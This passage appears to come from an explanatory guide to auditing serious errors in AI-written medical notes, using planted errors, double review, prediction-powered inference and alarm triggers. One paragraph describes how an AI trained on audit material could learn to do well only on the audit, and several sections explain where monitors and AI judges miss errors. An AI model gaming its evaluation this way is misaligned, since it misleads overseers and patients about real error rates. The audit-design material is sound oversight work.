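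The Houston Forensic Science Center has done something similar with its firearms examiners since 2015. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) describe how a separate quality division prepares mock cases that look like police evidence. The division aims for these cases to equal about 5% of the examiners' usual output. Staff mark some of the bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners can't see, and use the marks afterwards to trace each bullet to its gun.

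In 51 cases, the examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" on 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The auditors of the medical notes also need a rule for inconclusive answers, so they count "unsure" as a catch only if it sends the note for a second opinion.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, for several reasons:

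- **They can look artificial.** Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to test security staff. At one European airport, staff caught 88% of them, but Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that 34% of the images had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse.
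- **They may stand out from their surroundings.** Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 language models review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that an AI wrote to look right.
- **People plant the errors they can think of.** Programmers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many remain. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), this has worked for bugs that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones.

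Radiologists also do far better on planted errors than they appear to do in routine review. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study of 200 reports with planted errors, in which senior radiologists caught 89% and other radiologists and trainees caught 80%. Many of those errors were spelling mistakes or confusions of left and right. Routine scored review probably records well under half of significant discrepancies.

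If the clinicians catch 60% of planted errors but only 45% of real ones, the auditors will estimate an error rate of 0.375% when the true rate is 0.5%. The auditors can reduce this problem by copying real errors from earlier audits into new notes. But somebody noticed those errors, so they may still be easier to catch than the average error.

The auditors also run each planted error through the screen and make sure the set includes enough errors that the screen doesn't flag, since these may be harder for people to catch too. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in flagged notes but only 30% in unflagged ones, using 60% for both gives an overall error rate of 0.4%, which is too low.

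### Reviewing some notes twice

Second reviewers check 600 of the 2,000 flagged notes without knowing the first verdict. The auditors choose all 600 at random, so the sample includes notes that the first reviewer passed, as the Drogheda and Navan look-back did.

The auditors can use the second reviews to check whether the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. The 600 notes contain about 90 serious errors, and the first reviewers catch about 54. If the second reviewers catch 32 of those 54, their sensitivity to real errors is about 60%, with a margin of error of 13 points. This figure is probably a little high because an error that one person noticed tends to be easier for the next person to notice. If the second reviewers caught only 24 of the 54, or 44%, the auditors would have good reason to think the planted errors were too easy.

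False flags need separate treatment. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of correct notes, they will raise about 60 false flags in the unflagged sample and catch about four real errors. Each flag stands for 327 notes, so the auditors would estimate over 20,000 errors in a group that contains 2,000.

Two other clinicians check every reported error, and the auditors count it only if both agree. A planted error counts as caught only if it also passes this check, so the 60% sensitivity covers the whole process. The auditors could instead plant correct notes to measure the false flag rate, but they would need about 3,000 without a single false flag to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

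Even this check has to be strict. If the two clinicians wrongly upheld 5% of the 60 false flags, they would add three false errors to the four real ones, and the final estimate would rise from 0.5% to about 0.67%.

### Correcting the rate and its margin of error

Suppose the check removes all the false flags. On average, the clinicians will confirm 180 errors in the flagged sample and just under four in the unflagged one. After weighting, the recorded rate is 0.3%. The earlier correction formula then reduces to dividing by the sensitivity, which gives 0.3% / 0.60 = 0.5%.

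The corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty. Chance in which notes the sample includes and which errors reviewers catch adds a standard error of 0.106 points. The uncertainty in the 60% adds 0.041. Because the two are independent, the auditors add their squares:

√(0.106² + 0.041²) = 0.114 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.28% to 0.72%, or from 2,800 to 7,200 serious errors a month. With perfect reviewers, it would run from 0.34% to 0.66%. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would reduce the standard error only to 0.108 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty still comes from the unflagged notes.

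This calculation is rough because it rests on about four confirmed errors in the unflagged group. Simulation handles such small numbers better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a suitable method from a study of scientific peer review. For the notes, a computer draws a new version of the audit sample and a new value for the sensitivity, calculates the corrected rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Neither method allows for planted errors being easier to find than real ones, so the true rate could be higher than the interval suggests.

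### Keeping results apart from rewards

The company pays the clinicians for their time, regardless of what they find. A bonus for each completed review would encourage quick agreement, and a bonus for each error they report would encourage false flags. Each clinician privately sees how many planted errors they caught, while the auditors use only the group's average.

European airports are stricter and retrain staff who catch too few planted weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that staff may then learn to look for artefacts in the images instead of weapons.

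The people who built the AI also have an interest in a low error rate, so they don't choose the reviewers or write the planted errors. They can comment on a verdict but can't change it, whereas groups can change RADPEER's more serious scores. The company keeps the audit notes out of the AI's training data until the auditors stop using them, so that it doesn't train the AI to do well only on the audit.

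### Combining human and model labels

The screen has checked all 1,000,000 notes and the clinicians only 5,000. Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine the two without trusting the model's verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that amounts to

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (model rate in all notes − model rate in the sample),

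where *λ* (lambda) sets how much the model's verdicts count.

Suppose clinicians find errors in 0.5% of the notes in a simple random sample. The screen flags 2.1% of the sample but 2.0% of all notes, so the sample happens to include slightly too many flagged notes. Setting *λ* to 1 lowers the estimate to 0.4%, which is too large a correction because only 15% of flagged notes contain a serious error. Setting *λ* to 0.15 gives an estimate of 0.485%.

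The method is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the model is often wrong, because the model's average mistake affects both of its rates equally and cancels out. But a poor choice of *λ* adds noise. In this example, *λ* = 1 would raise the standard error from 0.10 to 0.19 points, and the best value would lower it only to 0.095, the same as proportional sampling, which uses the same information.

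The possible gain depends on the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and the clinicians'. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives 0.4 as a rule of thumb, but the screen reaches only 0.09. A model that caught 90% of serious errors and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of correct notes would reach about 0.62. With that model, 5,000 human reviews would be as informative as 13,000 without the model.

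Published results vary as much as this arithmetic suggests:

- *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested ways to limit the chance of failures that testers haven't yet seen. Prediction-powered inference cut the number of human labels needed from 3,045 to 896, while another way of using model labels raised it to 3,297.
- Choi and colleagues used human labels to measure an AI judge's mistakes and then corrected its results. On a set of text questions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge needed fewer human labels than direct random checking, even under ideal conditions. On questions with images, none did.
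- Liu and colleagues found that once they had sorted outputs into ten groups by automatic score, the best further correction reduced the average squared error by only 1 to 5% in their main tests.

The auditors therefore get most of this screen's benefit by using it to divide the notes into groups. If they later have a better model, they could give more human reviews to the kinds of output on which its ratings predict people's ratings poorly, as Kim (2026) suggests in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Adding more models may help less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

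Prediction-powered inference also treats the human verdicts as correct. If clinicians catch 60% of errors, it will precisely estimate the recorded error rate, 0.3%, which auditors must still correct for the clinicians' sensitivity. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) proposes using a small set of carefully settled cases to correct the ordinary human labels, then using the corrected labels to correct the model's.

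### Errors that come in clusters

Notes from the same clinic may share a poor microphone or a faulty template, so their errors tend to occur together. It would be convenient to pick 50 clinics and read 100 notes from each, but the 5,000 reviews would tell the auditors much less. If *m* is the number of notes from each clinic and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1, clustering multiplies the variance by

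1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives this formula for repeated judgements. With 100 notes from each clinic and *r* at only 0.05, the variance is almost six times as large, and the 5,000 reviews give about as much information as 840 independent ones. The auditors avoid this by drawing each note separately from the whole month's output.

Planted errors can cluster too. If the auditors made 100 planted errors by slightly changing 10 originals, and *r* was 0.3, they would have the equivalent of only 27 independent ones. The margin around the 60% sensitivity would grow from 10 points to about 18.

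One advantage of clustering is that a single repair can remove many errors. If one template produces 2,000 notes a month and half of them are seriously wrong, that template accounts for a fifth of all the serious errors. The auditors group confirmed errors by cause, then use software to search the full million notes for similar ones.

### A fresh baseline after each update

An update to the AI can change both how often it makes errors and which kinds it makes. Suppose the overall error rate stays at 0.5%, but the flagged notes contain 30% of the errors instead of 60%. Auditors who reviewed only flagged notes would see the error rate there fall from 15% to 7.5%. If they still assumed that flagged notes contained 60% of all errors, they would wrongly conclude that the overall error rate had halved.

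In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), for example, researchers replaced one small language model with another and tried to keep the miss rate below 10%. The miss rate averaged 9.9% when they set the threshold with fresh data from the new model, but 16.4% when they reused the old model's scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that auditors can reuse measurements of a judge's accuracy across models only if that accuracy stays the same.

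The auditors therefore start a new estimate after each update instead of pooling results from the two versions. They also plant errors in notes by the new version to measure again how many the screen catches. With one normal month of reviews before the update and one after, they have about a three in four chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate, but only about a one in ten chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%. In the first month after an update, they double the number of unflagged notes they review to 6,000.

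### When to widen the audit

The auditors write their rules in advance to avoid a delay like the six months that passed before the full review at Drogheda and Navan.

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm each month | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more confirmed errors in the 3,000 unflagged notes | About 1% | Review another 3,000 unflagged notes within a week |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 50 of the 100 planted errors | About 2% | Publish no new rate until the auditors have checked workload and training and repeated the test |
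| One confirmed error that could have killed a patient | n/a | Warn clinicians and search every note for the same fault |
| A patient or clinician reports a serious error | n/a | Check the note that day, then a random sample from the same clinic |
| The company changes the AI or the screen | n/a | Start a fresh baseline |

The first rule works because the auditors normally confirm about four errors in the unflagged sample. If the error rate in unflagged notes tripled, the rule would detect the change in about three months out of four, but it would detect a doubling in only about one month out of three. Lowering the trigger to eight errors would catch more real changes but raise the chance of a false alarm to 3%.

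When the first rule triggers, the auditors judge the alarm by the additional 3,000 reviews alone. Pooling the two samples would make the published rate slightly too low on average, because the new data would dilute unusually high counts while unusually low ones stayed as they were.

Frequent checks need stricter limits, because a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. The auditors can lower the chance of a false alarm on each test or use an "anytime-valid" method, like the one in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, which limits that chance however often they look. They return to the normal number of reviews only after a full month's sample meets the usual limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends resetting alarm thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes, and monitoring higher-risk systems more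 closely.

If the error rate is unacceptable, more auditing won't protect patients, and clinicians may need to check some notes before anyone uses them. Gibbs, Tibshirani and Han (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a way to choose which AI decisions an expert should check that keeps the share of errors nobody checks below a set limit. But the limit doesn't cover errors the expert misses while checking. If clinicians with 60% sensitivity checked all 20,000 flagged notes before release, they would remove 1,800 of the 5,000 serious errors, and 0.32% of notes would still be seriously wrong.
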